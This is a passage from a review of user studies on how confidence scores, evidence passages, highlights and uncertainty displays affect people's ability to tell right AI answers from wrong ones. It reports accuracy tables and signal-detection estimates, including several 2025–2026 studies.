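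A simpler approach has had more success. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an assistant from 0 to 10 after every question. The assistant added an argument for its next answer when trust fell below 5, and an argument against it when trust rose above 8. The rule was the same for everyone and involved no learning.

They tested the rule on two-choice science questions, using a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group. The results below come from moments when trust was either low or high.

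| Measure | Same display throughout | Display adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Underreliance, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These improvements are large, and reporting the two kinds of error separately makes the results more informative than a trivia score. In related tests with a simulated assistant, showing the same kind of argument on every question generally helped less than showing it selectively. But participants learned the right answer after each question, which gave them good reason to revise their trust, and people using a search engine rarely get such feedback. The rule also depends on asking people to rate their trust every time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how the session had gone, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings.

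Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, returned to Quizbowl with language models. Their 23 experienced players worked in teams, answered first without help, and then saw answers, confidence scores and written explanations from two AI teammates. Computers had improved relative to people since 2019. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, describes a match that year between a computer and four *Jeopardy!* champions as near the end of the period when people could still win. In the new tournaments, the human teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, against 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. After discussion, the teams were right 81.7% of the time.

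Over 1,440 decisions, teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The reported rate is 1.7%, but in most of the cases it covers, at least one AI teammate agreed with the team, so there was little pressure to change. When neither agreed, teams abandoned a correct answer in 12.9% of 62 cases. They were far worse at correcting their own wrong answers. When one AI teammate backed the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of 31 cases. So experts don't always ignore bad suggestions, particularly ones that agree with what they already think.

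Gor and colleagues also found that, when choosing between the two teammates, players tended to favour explanations that contained quotation marks or shared many words with the question. Both features were weak signs that the answer was right. Showing an understanding of the question and citing specific clues as evidence were better signs, but only citing clues also predicted what players chose. These are correlations, since nobody varied the explanations at random, and the tournaments included no novices. Still, even experienced players seem to find shared words, which the keyword highlights of 2019 marked, more convincing than they should.

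## Accepting or rejecting answers after reading or hearing the evidence

In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (2021), González, Bansal and colleagues counted how often people accepted a system's right and wrong answers, which the trivia experiments did not do. The paper is the published version of their 2020 study with the National League question. It compares seven ways of presenting an answer, five spoken and two on screen.

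### Seven ways to present an answer

The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of anonymised Google searches whose answers annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles. To answer them, the researchers trained Dense Passage Retrieval, then the most accurate system of its kind on this collection. They split Wikipedia into passages of about 100 words. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. The system scores each passage by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products, with a higher score indicating a likelier match. A third network then scores phrases in the best passages as possible answers. Because the answer is always a phrase copied from a passage, the text around it can serve as evidence.

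Neural networks often give confidence scores that do not match how often they are right. The researchers corrected for this with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into percentages.

One question asked how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* has. The shortest version of the reply was "two", and a second version added that the system was 41 percent confident. The other three gave the confidence score, the title of the Wikipedia article and evidence from it. One quoted a sentence about Netflix cancelling the show after two seasons. Another quoted the whole paragraph, which also mentioned a 200-million-dollar loss and some casting details. For the last, the researchers wrote a summary that covered the cancellation and the loss in about the length of the single sentence. Some groups heard the five versions in a synthetic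 voice, and others read the sentence or the paragraph version on screen.

Each version went to 75 workers, who each judged 40 answers with 15 cents at stake. They had to listen to the recording before choosing and could replay it, but were not allowed to look anything up. The instructions warned that the bonus might appear negative during the task, so workers apparently saw a running total and could tell from it whether an answer they had just accepted was right.

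### What evidence added to a confidence score

| Display | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence score | 68.1% | not tested |
| Score and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Score and paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Score and written summary | 71.3% | not tested |

These figures are accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The confidence score alone added 10.9 points to the bare answer, and a spoken sentence added another 7.5. Both gains were statistically significant. The score did more of the work than the evidence, which makes it an important comparison. (*QED* (2020), an earlier test of marked-up evidence, lacked one.)

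González and colleagues also report how often people accepted wrong answers. Because half the answers were right, the acceptance rate for right answers can be calculated from the other two figures. The two acceptance rates give rough estimates of discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c), because they are group averages.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
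| Confidence score, spoken | 76% | 40% | 0.97 | −0.23 |
| One sentence, spoken | 85% | 34% | 1.46 | −0.32 |
| One sentence, on screen | 81% | 32% | 1.36 | −0.21 |
| Paragraph, on screen | 85% | 30% | 1.57 | −0.26 |

Discrimination between right and wrong answers rose by roughly half while the threshold for accepting an answer hardly moved, so the evidence did not just make people more willing to accept answers. The spoken paragraph and summary helped less, leading people to accept more right answers than the confidence score did but not significantly fewer wrong ones.

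Even with the best display, people accepted three wrong answers in ten. (A more accurate system would give them fewer wrong answers to accept, whatever happened to that rate.)

The on-screen results need more caution than the spoken ones because nobody saw a confidence score on screen without evidence. Comparing on-screen evidence with the spoken score changes both the evidence and the medium, so only the spoken comparison isolates what the evidence added. The medium may not matter much for something so short, since a single sentence worked about equally well in either form. If so, a written score would probably also have given an accuracy of around 68%.

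A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the questions. They sensibly removed ambiguous ones and ones with a mistaken reference answer, but they also removed right answers whose evidence did not justify them. For example, the system correctly answered that Oscar Nuñez plays Oscar in *The Office*, but its evidence was only that he is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. They kept wrong answers with equally unhelpful evidence. As a result, a person could reject every unsupported answer without losing a right one.

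The researchers say the system produced such mismatches less often than good matches, but give no figure. If one right answer in ten had such a mismatch and people rejected all of those answers, accuracy with the spoken sentence would fall from 75.6% to about 71%, and its lead over the confidence score would shrink from 7.5 points to about 3. Evidence would probably still help, but by less than reported.

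The two versions of the paper also differ slightly in one of their five preregistered hypotheses, the predictions that the researchers recorded before running the study. In the 2020 version, González and colleagues predict that the summary will beat the confidence score. In the 2021 version, they predict that it will beat the single sentence. The results supported neither prediction, so the change doesn't affect any conclusions, but a preregistered prediction should not change.

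### Why listeners did worse with a paragraph

With a paragraph of evidence, readers were 77.6% accurate and listeners 70.4%, a significant difference. Listeners did significantly worse with the paragraph than with one sentence, and their accuracy was no longer distinguishable from that with the confidence score alone. Readers did 2.9 points better with the paragraph than with one sentence. González and colleagues describe the paragraph as the best display on screen, but that lead was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the extra text hurt listeners and did not harm readers.

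A reader can skip the casting details of *Marco Polo* and go back to the sentence about the cancellation, but a listener has to hear everything in order and remember the relevant part. Over 85% of the people who read the paragraph thought its length was right, compared with 30% of those who heard it.

Listeners were significantly less accurate with the summary than with the single sentence (71.3% against 75.6%), even though the two took about the same time to hear, so length was not the only difficulty. They were also more likely to call the summary long. The researchers attribute this to density, since the summary contains more facts in the same number of seconds. That seems plausible, but the summary was also a paraphrase, and some people may have found a quotation easier to judge.

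Reading was much faster than listening, with a median time per question of 10.4 seconds for the sentence on screen and 24.3 seconds for the spoken one, and accuracy was almost the same. The on-screen paragraph took 16.1 seconds, so readers spent nearly six more seconds on it than on the sentence, for a gain in accuracy that may not be real. González and colleagues subtract the length of the recordings from the spoken times and conclude that evidence speeds up decisions, from 8.3 seconds with the answer alone to 7.6 with a sentence. But people can think while they listen, so the subtraction also removes thinking time, and it removes the most when the recordings are longest.

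Participants' ratings did not reflect most of these differences. In every group given a confidence score or evidence, including the group that heard the paragraph, at least 80% of participants found the replies helpful.

In about half the usable comments from people who had heard only answers, they asked for a voice that changed with the system's certainty. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tests a similar idea on dictation. Its results suggest that people can catch more errors in a transcript read back to them if the audio changes with the recogniser's confidence.

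Judging a spoken answer by ear matters most for people who cannot check it on a screen. According to *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), blind people who want to check one may have to ask a sighted person, run a second device or test the system on something they already know, and by then the answer has finished playing.

### Three ways evidence misled people

People tended to accept wrong answers to the same questions, about 30% of the total. One annotator sorted these questions by what seemed to have gone wrong.

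Plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, and its evidence was that he was a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. This makes him a plausible candidate but has nothing to do with adoption. The correct answer was Saint William of Perth.

Word overlap accounted for 30 to 35%. This includes the National League question, where the same shared words seem to have misled both the system and the people who accepted its answer.

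**Prior belief** accounted for only 3 to 5% and appears as a category only in the 2020 version. The system answered "femur" when asked where the longest bone in the body is found. This names the bone without giving its location, but it sounds right because many people know that the femur is the longest bone. González and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of the answer to their tendency to rely on what they already believe. Some people may instead have been lenient, since the evidence also called the femur the thigh bone, which indicates where it is.

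Readers can correct the baseball answer by reading carefully. That isn't enough to settle the question about the saint, because they have to notice that something is missing and doubt the answer for that reason, much as with the missing background facts in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Making people read more slowly might therefore fix many of the overlap errors but leave most of the others.

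The confidence scores in these examples should have helped. The score was 37 percent for Saint Anthony and 17 percent for the femur. If those figures were accurate, accepting the answers lost about 4 cents and 10 cents on average, while rejecting them cost nothing. People accepted them anyway, so a good-sounding passage may have outweighed a poor score. The baseball answer had a score of 60 percent, which made accepting it a good bet based on the score alone. González and colleagues do not report how someone would have done by accepting every answer with a score above 50 percent without reading the evidence. That comparison would show whether people with evidence did better or worse than they would have by following the score.

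It is also hard to know how many of these errors the evidence caused. People who heard only the confidence score accepted 40% of wrong answers, and some of them might have accepted the answer "Saint Anthony" without hearing that he was a friar. Every group judged the same 120 questions, so the researchers could have compared how often people accepted each wrong answer with and without evidence. Questions where evidence raised acceptance would most clearly show people being misled. The percentages above reflect one annotator's interpretation of the errors people made when given evidence.

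### Explanations that did no better than confidence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Most previous studies had used an AI far more accurate than the people, so this team chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate and each could catch the other's mistakes.

In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Each participant labelled 50 reviews with an AI that was right on 84% of them. The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the law-school admission test, and an AI that was right on 65%. Each condition had about 100 people. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and earned bonuses for accuracy, but could not earn the full bonus by copying the AI.

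One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked as convincing. For the LSAT, they were written arguments of up to two sentences. The preparation book explained only the right options, so the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong one in the same style. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants in these groups therefore saw an argument for it that a researcher had written to sound reasonable.

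On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for its answer reached 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two. On all three tasks, confidence scores helped people do better than both the AI and people working alone.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and learned from the feedback to be wary.

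The researchers thought the problem was that people relied too much on the AI when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues checked this on the LSAT data with their method for separating how often people follow advice from whether they follow it on the right occasions. They found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

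### New facts or decisive facts

The two studies disagree even though they share an author and both compare explanations with a confidence score. González and colleagues explain the disagreement differently in the two versions of their paper. In 2020 they suggest that evidence passages give people new knowledge, whereas highlights on a review only mark text that people can already see. In 2021 they emphasise, much as Fok and Weld later argued, that one good passage can be enough to verify a factual answer, while the sentiment of a review can always change later in the text.

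The idea about new knowledge is plausible, but neither team tested it by varying the novelty of the information while holding the rest constant. Most people can judge a beer review by reading it (unaided participants were 82% accurate), so highlights have little to add. Few people know offhand how many seasons of *Marco Polo* there were, and participants who saw or heard only the answer did just 7 points better than a coin toss. However, the studies also differed in the AI's accuracy, the feedback and the kind of evidence.

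Later experiments suggest that new facts are not necessary. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, again used LSAT questions, with 80 university students in groups of 20. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six of the ten questions correctly. One group saw the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used, and another saw explanations by ChatGPT-5. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so neither kind of explanation added outside facts.

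| Display | Accuracy | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People given the AI's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone. This reverses the earlier result, although the groups were small. The explanations may have helped partly because Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so someone looking at a wrong recommendation could also read about the right answer and see that it fitted better. The confidence figures were also less useful than in the other studies, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. That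 would have made any explanation look better by comparison.

Pointing to text that is already on view can help too. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and marks the supporting text or part of an image on the page itself. Among 92 people, the markings raised accuracy at judging the answers from 65% to 77% and cut the time from 73 to 67 seconds. For tasks on a single page, the evidence was already there and people only had to find it. But text that readers overlook on a crowded page helps them about as little as missing text, so the distinction between new and visible information is less sharp than in the 2020 explanation.

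Giving people the evidence helps them less when they are willing to search for it themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. Some had the full article, and others had only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The two groups judged the answers about equally well, but those with the paragraphs were faster.

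The 2021 explanation fits these results better, because the display seems to help when it gives people enough to decide. Marking the right line of a timetable does this without adding any information to the page. The explanation also fits the errors that González and colleagues found. The passage about Saint Anthony was probably new to most of the people who accepted his name, but it did not help them decide whether that answer was right.

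## Experiments that highlight parts of the text

Highlighting the right line of a timetable helps because that line contains the answer. When a system's answer is wrong, there may be no text that supports it, but a system built to highlight text will still highlight something. Readers may notice the mistake when they read the highlighted words, or they may take the highlighting as a sign that the answer has support.

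### Linking the question to a sentence

The keyword highlights in the Quizbowl experiment marked words that the question and the evidence shared. *QED* instead marks phrases that refer to the same thing, whatever words they use. One of its questions is "how many seats in university of michigan stadium". An annotator picks the sentence that answers it, "Its official capacity is 107,601", and marks the number as the answer. The annotator then links "university of michigan stadium" in the question to "Its" in the sentence. Putting X in place of the linked phrases leaves two patterns:

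- how many seats in X
- X's official capacity is ANSWER

The sentence supports the answer if the linked phrases refer to the same thing and the second pattern answers the first. A reader can check these two conditions separately. In the baseball example, the links would expose the error, because the question is about one league and 30 is the total for both.

In a sample of 100 links, the two phrases matched word for word in only 12, so highlighting shared words would have missed many links or marked them only in part. The method needs a single sentence that answers the question, and annotators found one for 77% of the questions that had a correct short answer in the passage.

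To see whether the links help people spot errors, the researchers asked 354 raters to judge answers to questions from Natural Questions. Half the answers were wrong, and the raters knew that about half would be. Everyone saw the passage with the answer marked. One group saw only that, another also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted, and a third saw both that highlight and the linked phrases. The researchers made these highlights by hand to imitate a system that reasoned this way.

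Raters with the linked phrases rejected 49.7% of the wrong answers, and those with only the sentence highlighted rejected 47.1%. The overall results imply that raters with neither rejected about 44.6%. Raters accepted between 90% and 93% of the right answers whichever display they saw. Those with the linked phrases therefore rejected about five more wrong answers in every hundred than those with neither, but still accepted about half.

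Even this gain may not mean that raters got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between questions, and measured effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct judgement. The linked phrases raised the log-odds by 0.25 for wrong answers and lowered them by 0.25 for right ones, as would happen if raters had become slightly more suspicious of every answer. Highlighting only the sentence raised the log-odds by 0.15 for wrong answers and 0.10 for right ones, though neither increase was statistically clear. On these estimates, highlighting the relevant sentence helped raters at least as much as linking phrases did.

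### Adding a missing fact and then highlighting it

Goyal and colleagues used questions that take two facts to answer. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answered Alicia Vikander and showed a passage about the film. The passage did not mention that Vikander is Swedish, so only readers who already knew this could see that the answer was wrong.

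The experiment split 95 participants into four groups. Each participant judged ten answers, seven of which were right. One group saw only the original passage. Another also saw a second passage containing the missing fact, and a third saw both passages with the key sentences highlighted. For the fourth group, the second passage sometimes contained the missing fact and sometimes was only on the same topic.

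Adding the missing fact cut acceptance of wrong answers from 61% to 47% and left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged, at 88%, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting the key sentences left acceptance of wrong answers at 46%.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the highlights did not reduce overreliance, but their experiment was too small to show this. Each group had about 24 people, who saw three wrong answers each, so each percentage is based on roughly 70 judgements. Based on the reported standard errors, the highlights could have cut acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 15 points or raised it by 13. A useful effect as large as that of the missing fact itself could have gone unnoticed. The highlights may also have made the passages quicker to read, but the researchers did not report reading times.

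The group with mixed passages serves as a version of the test in which researchers replace the evidence with something irrelevant. These participants accepted 93% of right answers when the second passage was useful and only 74% when it was not, so they were clearly reading the passages. However, their doubts did little to help them reject wrong answers. They accepted 53% of wrong answers with a useful passage and 60% with an irrelevant one, a difference that could easily be chance.

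People's confidence in their mistaken judgements also rose, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, when they saw the missing fact, and was 3.86 when they also saw highlights. Goyal and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, but the rise has a p-value of 0.03, above the stricter 0.01 cut-off they set because they were testing many comparisons. Confidence in correct judgements rose slightly more, from 4.05 to 4.49, but the statistical evidence for that rise is even weaker. If both rises are real, confidence became a slightly better guide to which judgements were correct, even as it became too high for the mistaken ones.

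### Highlights that the system chooses

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) let language models decide which text mattered, whereas people had decided this in the experiments above. The method builds on chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its working and tags the same facts wherever it uses them. The tags appear on screen as coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the working back to the question.

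The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. The answers were to arithmetic word problems and questions about reading passages, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them, so the experiment isolates the effect of the highlighting unusually well.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
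|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Students varied a great deal, and a rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that the increase for right answers could be due to chance, while the increase for wrong answers probably is not.

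Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because language models are right more often than they are wrong. If the acceptance rates in the table stay fixed and both kinds of mistake count equally, students with highlights make more correct judgements than students without them once the system's accuracy passes about 75%. But above about 78%, students would do better still by accepting every answer without reading it, so checking with highlights is the best option only when accuracy is between about 75% and 78%.

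The likely reason is that the highlights show where the working uses facts from the question, but not whether it uses them correctly. A model can copy every number from an arithmetic problem, highlight each one and then multiply where it should have divided. A student who follows the colours will find that every number matches. Students may have saved some of the 15 seconds by not checking the steps in between.

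Tagging facts also made the models more accurate, by two to three percentage points on average across arithmetic, question answering and logic tasks. This reduces the number of wrong answers people see, but probably not by enough to offset their greater tendency to accept them. If accuracy rose from 85% to 88%, there would be a fifth fewer wrong answers, but the share of wrong answers that students accepted rose by more than half.

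### Highlighting evidence against the answer

The highlights so far mark text that the answer draws on or that people need to judge it. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also highlights text that contradicts the answer. Thirty people read answers beside their source documents and decided whether to cite each sentence as it stood. The documents supported some sentences without contradicting them. They supported other sentences but also contradicted them elsewhere, and the correct decision was not to cite those.

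Each participant used three displays, each with different answers. One showed the documents without highlights. In another, clicking a sentence turned the supporting text green. The third also turned contradicting text red.

| Display | Contradicted sentences that people declined to cite |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting text only | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting text | 51.9% |

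People caught more than twice as many conflicts with both colours as with green alone, a statistically clear difference. They seemed to do slightly worse with green alone than with no highlights, but that difference could easily be chance. Chu and colleagues suspect that green highlights make the evidence look complete, so people stop looking for conflicts. The students who saw highlighted working behaved similarly, which makes this explanation more plausible, but 30 people are too few to confirm it.

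With both red and green highlights, people correctly cited 85.8% of the sentences that had no contradiction. The other reported scores imply about 80% with green alone and 72% with no highlights, so the red highlights did not just make people reluctant to cite sentences. Without highlights, people also cited 72% of the contradicted sentences, which suggests they were not telling the two kinds apart.

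Chu and colleagues used highlights from human annotators instead of the paper's own system so that a system's mistakes would not affect the comparison. As a result, red text appeared exactly when the correct decision was not to cite the sentence, yet people cited almost half of the sentences with red evidence. By contrast, in the maze experiment with obvious errors, nobody followed a path that turned blue after crossing a wall. A contradiction between documents leaves more room for judgement than a wall, and some people may have decided that the supporting document was the better one.

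A real system would miss some contradictions. The one built by Chu and colleagues found about 88% of the contradicting links in its test set, most of which people had written for the purpose. It found 18 of the 24 that occurred naturally. If readers saw only green text for the quarter it missed, and behaved as they did with green text in the experiment, they would catch about 45% of natural conflicts. That is down from 52% but well above the 28% they caught without highlights.

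Red highlights also require a document that contradicts the answer. The baseball sentence contradicts the answer 30, so a system could mark it. But a system that searched only for passages about Saint Anthony might never find one that named Saint William.

### Colouring words the system is unsure of

A display can highlight uncertainty without finding evidence that contradicts the answer. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the display can colour the words that had a low probability. But a word can have a low probability because the model lacks information, such as a date, or because another word would fit equally well, such as "big" instead of "large". A false date can also have a high probability.

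Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested these highlights in an experiment with 400 people, using advice from the language model GPT-4o. Words with a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those below about 61% in pink. The researchers told participants that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how it was calculated. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Other groups saw plain advice, advice with a reminder to verify it, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

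On the law-school questions, the highlights made people significantly more likely to stick to their own answer when the advice was no better. People also seemed to follow good advice less often, though this could be chance. Bo and colleagues combine the two effects by dividing the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. The highlights did not significantly improve this ratio.

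The ratio rises when a display makes people warier, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In the signal detection model, a person with a d′ of 1 might follow 84% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.7. If the same person becomes much stricter while d′ stays at 1, they might follow 50% and 16%, a ratio of 3.1. The highlights did not raise the ratio significantly, even though greater wariness alone could have raised it.

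The results for the jellybean jars were no better. None of the displays improved appropriate reliance. People with highlights became less willing to adopt the model's estimate in full when it would have helped them, since they could do little with a doubtful estimate except trust it less.

The reminder to verify the advice was the only display that significantly improved the ratio on the law-school questions. People who saw it followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The reminder was the same every time, so it could not indicate which advice was wrong. It may have sent people back to the question, which contained everything they needed to check the advice. I would not rely much on this one result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it reviews, and Bo and colleagues expect people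 to stop noticing a warning they see every day.

### Uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared colouring individual words with showing uncertainty for larger parts of an answer. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

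A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw words in shades of red, with deeper shades for less probable words. The third group saw a diagram in which the researchers had split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each. The rest saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. The researchers got the figures for the diagram and the bar by prompting the model for confidence estimates.

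| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Claims and arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |

In estimates from a statistical model, colouring words significantly raised acceptance overall, by about six points for right and wrong answers alike. This is strange, because the display was meant to encourage caution. Perhaps most words in a typical answer have little or no colour, and people take that as a sign that those words are correct. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or the time they took.

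The diagram instead made people check less. They searched the web for 24.7% of answers, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they also opened fewer links. But they were better at choosing which answers to check, searching for 33.9% of the wrong ones and 15.7% of the right ones. (The researchers report a similar pattern for links, but those percentages are inconsistent with their overall rate.) People who saw a bar for the whole answer also reported searching more often when the answer was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%). People who saw coloured words or no uncertainty information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

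So the diagram and the bar helped people suspect the answers that needed checking, but these people still accepted about as many wrong answers as everyone else. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes between becoming sceptical, trying to check and checking successfully, and these people seem to have failed at the last step. The questions were hard for anyone without medical training. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong.

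Villavicencio and colleagues present their experiment as a comparison of how finely to show uncertainty. The displays also differed in how the researchers obtained and drew the figures, so the results cannot show that the level of detail caused the differences. The researchers chose not to correct the model's figures, although such figures are often too confident when the answer is wrong. That may explain why a single bar did so little here, while a confidence score clearly helped people in the experiment by González and colleagues, who had corrected their scores first.

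### What people make of a confidence label

Readers also have to understand what a colour or percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and found that they interpreted a figure such as 85% confidence in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so it didn't need checking again. Several people moved between interpretations during the same interview.

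In the researchers' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind looking for information online and reading the sources it gave. Most users (94.7%) said they checked answers some of the time, while 1.4% said they always did and 3.9% said they never did.

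Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people that tested confidence labels and source icons. It did not highlight any part of the answer, but it was large enough to detect small effects that the highlighting experiments would miss. Each person saw one answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Some answers were wrong. The physics answer, for example, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong drug dose was five times the correct starting dose.

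People who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62 on a five-point scale. They also rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right, yet these levels affected ratings as much as correctness did. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, which is consistent with a shift in people's threshold for accepting answers. But nobody had to accept or reject an answer, and a difference of 0.15 points might not change what many people do.

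The result does not make confidence information useless, because the label in this experiment, unlike a good confidence score, had no connection with accuracy.

### Discrimination, speed and readiness to accept

The acceptance rates from four of the experiments give rough estimates of discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c). The tasks differ too much to compare these estimates between experiments, but they are useful for comparing displays within the same experiment.

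| Experiment | Display | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QED* | Answer only | 1.17 | −0.72 |
| | Sentence highlighted | 1.36 | −0.75 |
| | Linked phrases added | 1.31 | −0.66 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No highlights | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| | Facts highlighted by the model | 1.14 | −0.45 |
| Chu and colleagues | No highlights | about 0 | −0.58 |
| | Supporting text | about 0.1 | −0.78 |
| | Supporting and contradicting text | 1.12 | −0.51 |
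| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| | Words | 1.02 | −0.69 |
| | Claims and arguments | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| | Whole answer | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Of the displays covered here, only highlighting both supporting and contradicting text greatly improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The conditions were favourable, however, because the highlights were always correct. Highlighting the sentence that contains the answer may improve this ability slightly. Colouring uncertain words mainly changed how willing people were to accept answers, making them more willing in one experiment and less willing in another.

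The highlights that a model chose for its own working saved the most time, but students who saw them became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the markings that *PageGuide* adds to web pages made people both faster and more accurate, probably because they didn't have to search the page. The students already had short pieces of working to read, and needed help judging the reasoning.

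This suggests using support highlights where people struggle to find the evidence, and being more careful with them where the evidence is easy to find but the answer may misuse it. In the second case, marking text that conflicts with the answer looks more promising than marking its support more clearly. Chu and colleagues have built a system that can mark conflicting text with reasonable accuracy, but they have not yet tested the system's own highlights, including its mistakes, on readers.

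## Experiments that compare written explanations with sources

With highlights, people still have to read the source text themselves. A language model can instead process the sources and write a short explanation of the evidence in them. This saves time, but the evidence is then described by the same system whose answer may be wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what people gain and lose by reading the explanation instead of the sources.

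### Checking claims with passages or explanations

The researchers asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

Five groups of 16 people saw different displays. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant, about 1,900 words in total. Instead of the paragraphs, a third group saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT used them to judge whether the claim was true. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

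The single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

| Display | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
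| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

(The two approximate figures are estimates, which weight the other columns by ChatGPT's accuracy.)

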